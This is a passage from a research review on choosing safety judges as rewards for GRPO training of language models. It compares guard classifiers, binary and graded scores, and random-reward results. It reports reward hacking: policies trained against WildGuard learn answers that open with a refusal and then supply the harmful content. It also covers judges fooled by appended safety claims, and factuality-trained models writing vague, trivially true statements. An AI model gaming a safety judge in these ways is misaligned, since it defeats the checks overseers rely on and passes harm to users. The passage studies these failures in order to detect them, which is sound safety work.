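Guard classifiers had much the same weakness. Lee and colleagues set each guard's threshold so that it was confident about the same share of responses as Jev was. WildGuard then had 33 confident misses and one confident false alarm, while Llama Guard 3 had 29 confident misses and four confident false alarms. Of the 30 responses that Jev had missed, WildGuard missed 16 and Llama Guard 3 missed 15. If the guards' errors had been unrelated to Jev's, each would have missed only three or four of those 30.

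Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a similar overlap outside safety. They had Jev and three LLM judges grade work such as essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. The LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict on 96 per cent of Jev's most confident errors, compared with the 50 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Agreement between two automated judges is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

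Jev did resist one kind of manipulation. When Lee and colleagues added an opinion, an appeal to authority or a claim of safety to the end of harmful responses, at most 1.7 per cent of its verdicts changed, and none of the confident ones did. Jev had been instructed to judge the content and ignore what a response claimed about its own safety, which may have helped. But Lee and colleagues did not try adding a refusal, which had fooled WildGuard.

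### The share and the amount of passed harm

A policy could exploit confident misses by producing more of them. To detect this, Lee and colleagues tracked two measures, both calculated on responses to harmful prompts. The share, which they call the gate-pass rate, is the fraction of harmful responses that the training judge confidently passes. The amount, or passed-harm rate, is the fraction of all responses that are harmful and confidently passed. A reference judge decides which responses are harmful. The two measures are related by

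$$\text{amount}=\text{share}\times\frac{\text{harmful responses}}{\text{all responses}}$$

so the share can rise while the amount falls, provided that harmful responses become rare fast enough. In the first Llama run with Jev, about 103 of every 1,000 responses were harmful in the first 50 steps. Jev confidently passed 15 of them. In the second half of training, 30 in every 1,000 were harmful and Jev passed about five. The share rose from 14 to 18 per cent, but the amount fell from 1.48 to 0.54 per cent. Training had removed 72 per cent of the harm that Jev caught or was unsure about, and 64 per cent of the harm that it confidently missed.

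Lee and colleagues use "concentration" for cases where the total remaining harm shrinks but the judge fails to detect a larger share of it. If the amount of undetected harm rises, they call it "escape". Distinguishing the two requires measuring that amount as well as the share.

Confident misses became rarer even though they earn almost full reward, probably because the policy's refusals generalize. As it learns to refuse requests whose harmful answers Jev catches, it also refuses similar requests whose answers Jev would have missed.

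The table gives the results for the basic Jev reward and for WildGuard. Each entry compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299. The first three columns use Qwen3Guard as the reference judge.

| Policy, reward and run | Harmful responses (%) | Share passed (%) | Amount passed (%) | Amount passed, gpt-oss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Jev, 1 | 10.3 → 3.0 | 14.3 → 18.1 | 1.48 → 0.54 | 0.70 → 0.44 |
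| Llama, Jev, 2 | 13.9 → 4.0 | 12.5 → 32.1 | 1.74 → 1.30 | 1.12 → 0.72 |
| Qwen, Jev, 1 | 13.6 → 4.5 | 11.9 → 26.4 | 1.62 → 1.19 | 0.97 → 0.56 |
| Qwen, Jev, 2 | 13.0 → 3.7 | 8.7 → 12.2 | 1.14 → 0.45 | 1.43 → 0.45 |
| Llama, WildGuard, 1 | 8.8 → 0.4 | 3.1 → 55.2 | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.95 → 2.01 |
| Llama, WildGuard, 2 | 10.1 → 0.6 | 1.5 → 33.0 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 1.18 → 1.54 |

Lee and colleagues trained 11 policies with Jev's probability as the reward, including four with an added helpfulness term and three with weaker or stronger pressure to change. The amount fell in all 11 when measured with Qwen3Guard, and in seven the fall was too large to attribute to chance. It fell in 10 when measured with gpt-oss. The share usually rose. In two Llama runs that rounded Jev's probability to 0 or 1, the amount clearly rose.

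These results are encouraging for a probability reward, because the policies did not learn to produce more of the harm that Jev misses within 300 steps. Longer runs might have gone differently, and the rising share shows that the same judge would provide less and less training signal as training continued.

### The refusals that WildGuard rewarded

With WildGuard as the reward, the two reference judges differed on whether harmful answers that WildGuard confidently rated safe became more common. By Qwen3Guard's labels, almost no harmful answers remained by the end of training, and the rate of those that WildGuard confidently rated safe did not clearly change. By gpt-oss's labels, that rate roughly doubled in the first run, from 0.95 to 2.01 per cent, and rose less clearly in the second.

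Most of the responses behind this rise open with a refusal and then supply what the user asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. Feng and colleagues' results would predict this pattern. WildGuard had the strongest refusal shortcut of the nine guards they tested, and here a policy trained against it produced answers that the shortcut rewards.

Qwen3Guard missed far more of these responses than expected from its 6 per cent flip rate in Feng and colleagues' test. This may be because training had selected answers that a guard would pass, whereas Feng and colleagues added a fixed sentence to existing answers. gpt-oss may also have been too strict and labelled some harmless answers as harmful. No human checked the answers, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

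Public benchmarks gave mixed results, and a project that ran only HarmBench would have concluded that WildGuard was a good reward. Attack success on HarmBench fell from 28.7 per cent to 4.0 and 6.3 per cent in the two WildGuard runs, about as low as in the better Jev runs. On StrongREJECT, where a higher score means more harmful help, the WildGuard policies scored 0.046 and 0.031, compared with 0.018 for the untrained model and 0.009 and 0.013 for the Jev policies.

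Liu, Jiang and colleagues, who created Self-RedTeam, argue that their gains with guard rewards were real. They offer three pieces of evidence:

- A model trained with Qwen3Guard did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than one trained with WildGuard, even though WildGuard helped to measure the results.
- When other language models generated attacks and either GPT-4o or HarmBench's classifier judged the answers, training still reduced attack success, by 31 per cent on average.
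- The models also improved on benchmarks such as XSTest and StrongREJECT, which come with their own labels for how a model should respond.

The second result is the most persuasive, because neither of its judges had supplied the training rewards. The first is weaker than it looks, because refusals can cause both WildGuard and Qwen3Guard to misclassify answers. The third depends on how the evaluation detects refusals, since an answer that refuses and then complies could count as a success. Guard rewards clearly removed a good deal of harm in both Self-RedTeam and Lee and colleagues' runs, but the three results don't show what kind of harm remained.

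The refusal shortcut can't explain every disagreement between judges. After Qwen3-4B was trained with the hybrid reward, WildGuard rated many of its responses safe that Qwen3-235B rated unsafe. WildGuard labelled few responses as refusals overall, and it would probably have labelled more if most of the disputed responses had opened with a refusal. WildGuard therefore probably missed most of them for some other reason.

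### What human annotators found

Lee and colleagues also had two people label 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs with Jev. Half were responses on which Jev was unsure or the two automated judges disagreed.

| Verdicts of the automated judges | Responses | Harmful according to the final human label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev and Qwen3Guard both pass | 98 | 0.1 |
| Jev passes, Qwen3Guard flags | 60 | 13.3 |
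| Jev is unsure | 40 | 22.5 |

The 0.1 per cent is an estimate for all such responses in the late rollouts, most of which were plain refusals. "Flags" here includes Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label. The measure of passed harm uses a stricter definition that counts only the "unsafe" label. Of the 18 responses labelled "unsafe", 11.1 per cent were harmful.

Qwen3Guard had therefore flagged seven to nine responses for every one whose final label was harmful. By the end of the two audited runs, it classed a little over 1 per cent of responses as harmful but confidently passed. Multiplying that share by 11.1 per cent gives about 0.12 per cent, or roughly one response in 800. This estimate is rough because it rests on two harmful responses out of 18 and leaves out harmful responses that Qwen3Guard also passed. The annotators found two of those, and the group they came from makes up most of the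 rollouts, so the true figure could be about twice as high.

The annotators often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They never agreed that a confident miss was harmful. If one annotator's judgement is enough to count a response as harmful, the harmful share of the flagged passes rises from 13.3 to 33.3 per cent. Rao and colleagues report a similar agreement statistic, with a value of 0.50, for the three people who labelled harm in WildGuardTest. Lee and colleagues' sample contained many more borderline responses, which would lower agreement even among careful annotators.

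Much of Jev's apparent blind spot may therefore be content on which people also disagree. That makes its misses less alarming, but it also means that no available label is enough to determine whether a policy is exploiting them. The audit covered only the end of training, so it can't show whether misses that people consider harmful became more or less common. Two frontier LLM judges caught only one of the ten confident misses whose final label was harmful.

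### How much two runs can show

Repeating a run with a different random seed often changed the result as much as changing the reward. On Llama, the basic Jev reward reduced passed harm by 64 per cent in one run and by 25 per cent in the other. The increase under WildGuard, as measured with gpt-oss, was statistically significant in only one of two runs.

Results also changed within a run. In the second Llama run with Jev, HarmBench attack success was 3.3 per cent at step 100, 1.3 per cent at step 200 and 15.3 per cent at step 300. In the first WildGuard run, it was 38.3 per cent at step 100, worse than before training, and 4.0 per cent at the end. Developers who test only the final checkpoint could easily accept a bad reward or reject a good one. Lee and colleagues recommend testing several checkpoints.

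It is reasonable to conclude from the answers that a model trained with GRPO can exploit WildGuard's refusal shortcut, but there are too few runs to know how often this would happen. Neither study trained a reasoning model. The risk could be greater for such models if the guard also reads the trace, because a trace that debates whether to refuse would contain refusal wording even when the model ends up complying.

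### A four-stage check

Lee and colleagues turned their method into a procedure for validating any judge that outputs probabilities.

1. Before training, fix the judge's questions and choose the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 95 per cent of confident verdicts are correct.
2. Run the judge on human-labelled responses. Count confident misses and false alarms, and add sentences to the responses to see whether its verdicts change.
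3. Train a policy with the judge as the reward, and measure the amount of passed harm with two reference judges. A clear fall passes, and a clear rise means that the project needs another judge or another form of reward. If the change is unclear, or the second reference judge finds a clear rise, go to the next stage.
4. Have people label a sample of late responses, including ones that the judge passed with confidence.

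Updating the judge to a new version means repeating the second and third stages and checking that the old threshold still works, while switching to a different judge means repeating all four stages. When TypeSafe updated Jev, rescoring 4,324 labelled responses cost 14 cents. The new version agreed with the old one on at least 98 per cent of them and had 29 confident misses instead of 30, so the update had not fixed the weakness.

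Lee and colleagues set only the threshold rule in advance and based the other criteria on their results, so the procedure still needs to be tested on a judge that wasn't used to develop it. The third stage also depends on choosing reference judges with different weaknesses. With Qwen3Guard as the only reference judge, they would have missed the problem with WildGuard.

Their second stage used sentences claiming that a response was safe, but no refusals. Adding Feng and colleagues' three refusal sentences would have taken almost no effort and exposed WildGuard's weakness before any training.

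## Binary scores, graded scores and groups without a training signal

Even a scorer that makes no mistakes can give GRPO no training signal. If all eight answers to a harmful request are harmful, a yes-or-no scorer correctly gives each of them 0, and the model learns nothing from a prompt on which it badly needs to change. A graded scorer can usually still rank the answers, but its ranking may reflect noise.

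### How often a group contains both outcomes

Let p be the probability that one response to a given prompt is safe, and suppose the G responses in a group are independent. All of them are safe with probability p<sup>G</sup>, and all are unsafe with probability (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>. In every other case the group contains both kinds, so the probability of a mixed group is

$$P_{\mathrm{mix}}=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

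If 5 per cent of responses are safe and G is 8, the chance that all eight are unsafe is 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or about 66 per cent. The chance that all eight are safe is negligible, so the chance of a mixed group is about 34 per cent.

| Safe responses to the prompt (%) | Mixed groups, G = 8 (%) | G = 16 (%) | G = 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99 | over 99 | over 99 |
| 10 | 57 | 81 | over 99 |
| 5 | 34 | 56 | 96 |
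| 1 | 8 | 15 | 47 |

The formula is symmetrical, so a prompt with 95 per cent safe responses also yields mixed groups 34 per cent of the time. The lack of signal matters much less there, because the model already handles the prompt well, but GRPO treats the two cases alike. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also warns that loss curves and accuracy can look stable after updates have stopped working. A safety project should therefore log the shares of all-safe and all-unsafe groups separately.

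The formula also applies to only one prompt at a time. If a model always refuses half of its harmful prompts and always complies with the other half, its average safe rate is 50 per cent, but no group contains both safe and unsafe responses. Using an average rate in the formula therefore overestimates the number of useful groups whenever prompts differ in difficulty.

Larger groups help, but generating 64 responses takes eight times as much compute as generating eight. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), a mathematics study, used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With groups of four, 69 per cent of the groups in one run gave no gradient, and the model gained only 2.9 percentage points in 200 steps. With groups of eight, it reached 81.7 per cent accuracy. The recommended fix gives every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer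 −1, without comparing answers within the group. This reached 85.8 per cent with groups of eight. In safety training, this fix would keep reinforcing refusals on prompts the model already refuses every time, which could make over-refusal worse.

A project can also discard prompts whose sampled responses all get the same score, as the Qwen team did before training with its guard model. This saves compute, but it removes the harmful prompts that the model always fails on.

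### When every answer is unsafe

Chen and colleagues studied this problem before designing Beacon, their replacement for plain GRPO. They trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts, using yes-or-no safety rewards and eight responses per prompt. In half of the groups, all eight responses were unsafe. If all the prompts were equally hard, this would mean that about 8 per cent of responses were safe, but a mixture of easy prompts and very hard ones would produce the same figure.

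On the hardest prompts, the share of unsafe responses stayed high throughout training, and the models complied in increasingly varied ways instead of learning to refuse. Chen and colleagues measured this variety with semantic entropy, which is higher when responses differ more in meaning.

Their explanation involves the entropy bonus, a term that some projects add to the objective to keep a policy's responses varied. When every advantage is zero, only this bonus and the KL penalty remain:

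$$J_{\mathrm{reg}}=-\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\lambda_H H(\pi_\theta)$$

Here H is the entropy of the policy, and the two λs are weights. Among a set of unsafe responses with equal rewards, the policy that maximises this expression satisfies

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}+\lambda_H}$$

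Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1, so α is ½ and each response's new probability is proportional to the square root of the old one. If the reference model gives one harmful answer 90 per cent of the time and a different harmful answer 10 per cent of the time, the new shares are 75 and 25 per cent, so the answers are more varied but no safer.

The proof assumes that every response within reach is unsafe. Suppose instead that the model gives a harmful answer 99 per cent of the time and refuses 1 per cent of the time. The same square-root rule would raise the refusal rate to 9 per cent, and the chance of a mixed group of eight would rise from 8 per cent to more than 50. An entropy bonus could therefore help a policy produce its first refusals. The proof shows how the bonus can make unsafe answers more varied, but not that the bonus does harm overall. The proof also does not apply to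 projects that follow *DeepSeekMath*, whose version of GRPO has no entropy bonus.

### Filtering rollouts and adding safe answers

Beacon makes two changes to what GRPO learns from, the first of which is trajectory filtering. After computing the advantages, Beacon pairs the highest-ranked rollout with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It keeps the three pairs with the widest gaps and drops the fourth, which contains the two rollouts in the middle. Keeping three quarters of the rollouts gave better results than keeping all, half or a quarter of them at each of three Qwen3 sizes.

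Removing the filter from the full method on Qwen3-8B raised the average safety error from 1.9 to 5.4 per cent, more than removing the safe reference answers did. The filter drops only the quarter of rollouts nearest the average, which have little influence, and it can't produce a training signal from a group whose rewards are all equal. An effect this large is therefore hard to explain, so the result needs replication.

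The safe reference answers address all-unsafe groups more directly. Each harmful prompt comes with one complete safe response, y*, and the objective for that prompt becomes

$$J_h=J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta\big(y^*_t\mid q,\,y^*_{<t}\big)$$

where q is the prompt, T is the number of tokens in the reference response, and λ is 1. The added term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the trace and the answer. It doesn't depend on any reward, so it pushes the policy towards a safe response even when all eight rollouts are unsafe. Beacon applies it to every harmful prompt, including those whose groups already provide a signal. In the ablation, adding the references to filtered GRPO raised the share of safe rollouts on harmful prompts from 24 to 50 per cent.

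The references come from *ThinkSafe* and don't require a stronger model. A frozen copy of the starting model answers each harmful prompt after being told, in an extra instruction, that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. Llama Guard 3 filters out responses it classifies as unsafe, and the model is then trained on the rest with the extra instruction removed from the prompts. This works because a model that usually complies can often still recognise a harmful request and refuse when told to.

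### Beacon against other versions of GRPO

Chen and colleagues compared Beacon on Qwen3-8B with three variants of GRPO that other researchers had developed for weak or missing signals:

- GDPO, from Liu, Dong and colleagues, normalises each reward separately, which can't help when every reward is the same for all rollouts.
- NGRPO adds an imaginary top-scoring response when it computes a group's mean and standard deviation. An all-unsafe group then gets negative advantages.
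- MDP-GRPO samples responses at several temperatures to make them more varied and changes the advantage formula so that equal rewards still give a signal. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, developed it for instructions with several constraints, where it improved strict compliance by up to 5 per cent on a small Llama model.

The table also includes *ThinkSafe*, which fine-tunes on the reference answers without reinforcement learning. The last two columns give the average safety error, which includes over-refusal, and the average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks.

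| Method | Harmful responses, HarmBench (%) | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak (%) | Average safety error (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1 | 38.4 | 19.6 | 76.1 |
| GRPO | 27.7 | 30.1 | 15.5 | 78.1 |
| GDPO | 28.7 | 31.5 | 16.1 | 77.6 |
| NGRPO | 27.1 | 32.3 | 16.1 | 78.5 |
| MDP-GRPO | 28.6 | 31.4 | 16.5 | 78.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 23.2 | 23.2 | 12.5 | 78.7 |
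| *ThinkSafe* | 9.1 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 78.4 |
| Beacon | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 80.6 |

None of the three variants had a lower average safety error than plain GRPO. A likely reason, at least for NGRPO, is that penalising eight unsafe answers gives the policy no signal about what to write instead. If the policy rarely refuses, much of the probability removed from those answers may go to other unsafe ones.

The comparison favours Beacon, however, because its reference answers provide supervision that GRPO, GDPO, NGRPO and MDP-GRPO lack. *ThinkSafe* achieved about 85 per cent of Beacon's reduction in error by fine-tuning on such answers alone. Beacon without them reached a similar error rate of 4.7 per cent. Each approach alone removed most of the error, and combining them removed more than half of what was left.

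Beacon also takes graded scores from the reward model ArmoRM, unlike the preliminary study, which used yes-or-no rewards. Graded scores seldom tie exactly, so a group rarely lacks a training signal. If the other methods used the same scores, they had few groups that needed repair, and their poor results are weak evidence of how they would perform with a yes-or-no reward.

Llama Guard 3 both filtered the reference answers and measured harmful responses, so Beacon might have learned only to satisfy that classifier. The assessments by GPT-6 and human annotators, which also covered the other methods, make this unlikely.

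| Method | Error, guard classifiers (%) | Error, GPT-6 (%) | Error, human annotators (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.5 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| *ThinkSafe* | 4.5 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Beacon | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

All three evaluators ranked the methods in the same order, with similar gaps between them. Beacon was also the most resistant to four kinds of attack, which succeeded against it 1.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 6.6 per cent for *ThinkSafe* and 11.8 per cent for GRPO.

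The gains were less consistent on the DeepSeek-R1 distillations. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the average error was 6.3 per cent with Beacon and 16.1 per cent with GRPO, but the rate of harmful responses to HarmBench prompts was higher with Beacon, at 20.9 per cent compared with 18.8 per cent. Much of Beacon's advantage in average error came from fewer refusals of harmless questions.

### The same judge with and without its probabilities

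A graded score can also provide a training signal when every answer in a group falls on the same side of the cut-off. Suppose a judge gives six answers a 5 per cent probability of harm and two a 40 per cent probability. With a binary reward and a cut-off at 50 per cent, all eight answers earn 1, so the group provides no signal. If the reward is instead one minus the probability of harm, the six earn 0.95 and the two earn 0.60, which gives advantages of +0.58 and −1.73.

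Lee and colleagues tested this difference with Jev, their commercial judge, by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each kind of reward. The table gives the results for two random seeds. "Passed harm" is the share of responses to harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe but Jev confidently passed.

| Measure | Probability reward | Yes-or-no reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-prompt groups without a signal (%) | 75 / 70 | 92 / 92 |
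| Harmful responses late in training (%) | 3.0 / 4.0 | 16.5 / 12.4 |
| Passed harm, early to late (%) | 1.48 → 0.54 / 1.74 → 1.30 | 2.41 → 3.93 / 2.00 → 3.74 |
| HarmBench attack success (untrained: 28.7%) | 4.0 / 15.3 | 16.3 / 16.7 |
| OR-Bench-Hard refusals (untrained: 28.7%) | 25.6 / 15.7 | 9.0 / 24.0 |

With the yes-or-no reward, passed harm rose significantly in both runs even though HarmBench scores improved. A project that relied on HarmBench would have missed the problem. The probability reward was clearly better on HarmBench in only one of the two runs.

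Each training step included about 13 harmful prompts. The yes-or-no reward gave a signal on roughly one of them and the probability reward on three or four. Many groups lacked a signal even with the probability reward, probably because Llama often produced the same short refusal eight times. On Qwen2.5-7B, only 40 per cent of groups lacked a signal with that reward.

The number of informative groups is a more convincing explanation than the size of the signal in each group. Lee and colleagues also describe the yes-or-no signal as oversized, because its spread within a group was about 0.41, compared with 0.06 for probabilities. But GRPO divides by that spread, so the advantages have the same overall size in both cases.

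The experiment may also have changed the balance between safety and helpfulness. The yes-or-no reward replaced the probability only on harmful prompts, while other prompts kept a graded penalty for refusing. Harmful prompts therefore had less influence on training, while harmless ones probably kept most of theirs. Results on OR-Bench-Hard are inconclusive about this shift, because the yes-or-no reward reduced refusals with one seed and increased them with the other. Using yes-or-no rewards on all prompts, or adding harmful prompts to make up for the lost groups, would show how much of the damage, if any, came from a shift in balance.

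The evidence comes from one chat model and two seeds. When Lee and colleagues divided the prompts by subject afterwards, the rise in passed harm was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points. The rise on the other prompts was 1.1 and 1.2 points, but they accounted for more than half of the total rise because health prompts made up only about a tenth of the harmful prompts. With gpt-oss-120b, the second reference judge, the change on health prompts was not significant.

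A shortage of training signal doesn't always increase the harm that a judge misses. Lee and colleagues also trained both models on yes-or-no verdicts from another judge, GPT-4o-mini, which left 85 to 88 per cent of harmful-prompt groups without a signal. The harm that this judge missed rose slightly on Llama and fell slightly on Qwen, but none of these changes was significant.

### The costs of a graded score

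The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends graded rewards only if the score closely matches the real goal, because they give different scores to answers of different quality. Otherwise, finer scores give a policy more ways to earn reward without giving better answers.

GRPO can magnify small scoring errors because it divides reward differences by the group's standard deviation. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) notes that with yes-or-no rewards and up to 16 responses, the standard deviation of a group containing both scores is at least 0.24. In a group of eight the minimum is 0.33, so GRPO magnifies differences at most about threefold. Graded rewards have no such minimum. At a standard deviation of 0.06, GRPO magnifies differences about 17 times, whether they reflect real harm or a judge's sensitivity to wording. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model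 Generations*, removing the division helped with noisy graded rewards but made no difference with yes-or-no mathematics rewards.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Discretizing Reward Models* that a graded scorer can give equally good answers very different scores. They asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019 and scored six correct names and two wrong ones with ArmoRM, the reward model that Beacon uses. Treating the eight names as one GRPO group gives the advantages below.

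| Answer | Correct? | ArmoRM score | Advantage, ArmoRM | Advantage, yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | 0.084 | +1.90 | +0.58 |
| Simona Halep | Yes | 0.074 | +1.39 | +0.58 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | 0.048 | +0.05 | +0.58 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | 0.042 | −0.26 | +0.58 |
| Jack Sock | No | 0.035 | −0.63 | −1.73 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | 0.032 | −0.78 | +0.58 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | 0.031 | −0.83 | +0.58 |
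| Martina Hingis | No | 0.031 | −0.83 | −1.73 |

Training on the ArmoRM scores would favour the singles champions and discourage two correct answers more strongly than a wrong one. The equivalent in safety training would be preferring one style of refusal over an equally good one.

Their remedy groups answers whose scores are too close to distinguish. It scores each answer several times while randomly switching off 2 per cent of the reward model's connections, and uses the variation to estimate how uncertain each score is. Answers that probably deserve the same score share a rank, and the rank becomes the reward. In GRPO training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight rollouts, the ranks did better than the raw scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and were never clearly worse. The method made training about 15 per cent slower. The tests covered mathematics and instruction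 following, so they don't show whether the method would erase real but small differences in harm.

The strongest evidence for yes-or-no rewards in reasoning models concerns factual accuracy. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO. A response scored 1 if a verifier found no conflict with retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. They compared this reward with VeriScore, the share of a response's claims that the documents support. On Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9 per cent to 37.5 with the yes-or-no reward and to 40.6 with VeriScore. The win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general answers, barely changed with the yes-or-no reward (54.7 to 53.9 per cent) but fell to 42.2 with VeriScore, because that model had learned to write vague statements that were trivially true.

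Rounding a graded score doesn't necessarily bring the same benefit. When Chen, Asai and colleagues turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a cut-off at 0.5, the model still became less useful. Their own reward probably worked better because it depended on whether the whole response was free of errors. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the policy still exploited this reward by writing very short, uninformative answers. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. *Echo-N1* (2025), which trains models for empathetic conversation, also found that discrete rewards worked better than continuous ones and delayed reward hacking.

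These findings are consistent with the Jev results. A policy can raise its share of supported claims by adding trivial ones, whereas Jev's probability concerns a single question about the whole response. The best choice of score depends on what it measures as well as how finely it is graded.

A probability reward also depends on calibration, meaning how closely a judge's probabilities match how often it is right. On human-labelled responses, Lee and colleagues found an average gap of 1.4 percentage points for Jev, 4.9 for Llama Guard 3 and 5.6 for WildGuard. An overconfident judge puts nearly all its probabilities close to 0 or 1, so its graded reward behaves much like a binary one. But good calibration isn't enough for GRPO. If a judge gave every response a 10 per cent probability of harm and 10 per cent of responses were harmful, it would be perfectly calibrated but provide no signal. GRPO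 needs the judge to rank different answers to the same prompt correctly, which the usual measure of calibration doesn't test.

A graded score does not prevent exploitation either. WildGuard's probabilities left 72 to 74 per cent of harmful-prompt groups without a training signal, about the same as Jev's, but the WildGuard runs produced the answers that refuse and then comply.

Some projects use a score between the two extremes. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a five-point score from Qwen3-32B, which judged both safety and helpfulness on safety prompts. Equally good refusals can tie on such a scale, and a vague harmful answer can still score above a detailed one. TARS, from Kim and colleagues, gives full reward to every answer below a harm threshold and grades only the rest. Lee and colleagues didn't test scores with three or five levels, so their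 comparison can't show how many levels a safety reward needs.

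## How much random reward error GRPO tolerates

Every scorer misjudges some answers, whatever scale it uses. The effect of these errors on training is easiest to measure in mathematics and programming, where researchers can corrupt a chosen share of the rewards and then test the trained model against correct answers. Some of these experiments seem to show that GRPO barely needs accurate rewards.

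### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five yes-or-no rewards. All five raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the known solution | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
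| Incorrect label | Matching a common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting anything in the answer box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to the model's existing habit of reasoning in Python code, which it couldn't run. Before training, it did this in 65 per cent of its responses. Those responses were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the others. After training with spurious rewards, more than 90 per cent of responses contained code.

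Random rewards can reinforce a model's existing habits because of GRPO's clip. They raise a token's probability as often as they lower it, so without the clip the changes would cancel out on average. With ε at 0.2, the clip's limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the token's old probability. A token that starts at 0.9 can't reach the upper limit, which would be 1.08, but it can fall to the lower limit of 0.72, below which the clip blocks further decreases and still allows increases. Common tokens therefore tend to become more common. This can't happen with one update per batch, because the clip then has no effect.

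Models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, generally improved little with spurious rewards, and some got worse. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little on AIME 2025, a competition held after its training data were collected. Rewards other than the correct one changed its accuracy there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

### Test questions the model had already seen

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was reproducing memorised MATH-500 answers. Given the first 60 per cent of each question, it completed 54.6 per cent of the questions word for word and answered 53.6 per cent correctly. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8 per cent and answered 2.4 per cent correctly. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than both models, Qwen completed none of the questions and answered 2 per cent correctly. Qwen's pre-training data probably included many MATH-500 questions with their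 solutions.

Wu and colleagues then trained the same model on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen before. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model. They also found that part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the chat template, which had lowered its score before training.

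The arithmetic test is strong evidence against learning from random rewards in general, but it doesn't rule out the code explanation, since writing code without running it may help less with long sums than with competition problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation by tracing the recall of leaked answers to particular layers of the network. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change how varied a model's outputs are. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies of scoring errors, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), considers the cause unresolved.

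Under any of these explanations, the random reward carried no information about which answers were right, so the gains are weak evidence of how much error GRPO tolerates. They do show that evaluation scores can rise even when the reward is uninformative. This could also happen in safety training, because chat models can already refuse and almost any reward might make refusals more common. A safety project could check for this with a control run that uses random rewards, one of the baselines Gupta and Joshi recommend.

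### Why independent errors shrink the signal

A false positive is a wrong answer that earns the reward, and a false negative is a right answer that doesn't. In safety training, these are missed harms and false alarms. Let f<sub>+</sub> be the share of wrong answers that pass and f<sub>−</sub> the share of right answers that fail. Suppose the errors are independent, so that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right and not on its topic or wording. A right answer then earns 1 − f<sub>−</sub> on average, and a wrong one earns f<sub>+</sub>. The difference is

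$$J=(1-f_-)-f_+=1-f_+-f_-$$

J is the average reward for right answers minus the average reward for wrong ones. With a perfect scorer, J is 1. If 10 per cent of wrong answers pass and 20 per cent of right answers fail, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1, so J is 0.7.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, which the errors also change. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) both derive J/σ as the average difference in advantage between right and wrong answers in large groups. The table uses this formula to compare the signal from a noisy scorer with that from a perfect one.

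| Right answers to the prompt (%) | Signal left, 10% false positives only (%) | Signal left, 10% false negatives only (%) | Signal left, 10% false positives and 20% false negatives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56 | 95 | 45 |
| 50 | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| 95 | 95 | 56 | 36 |

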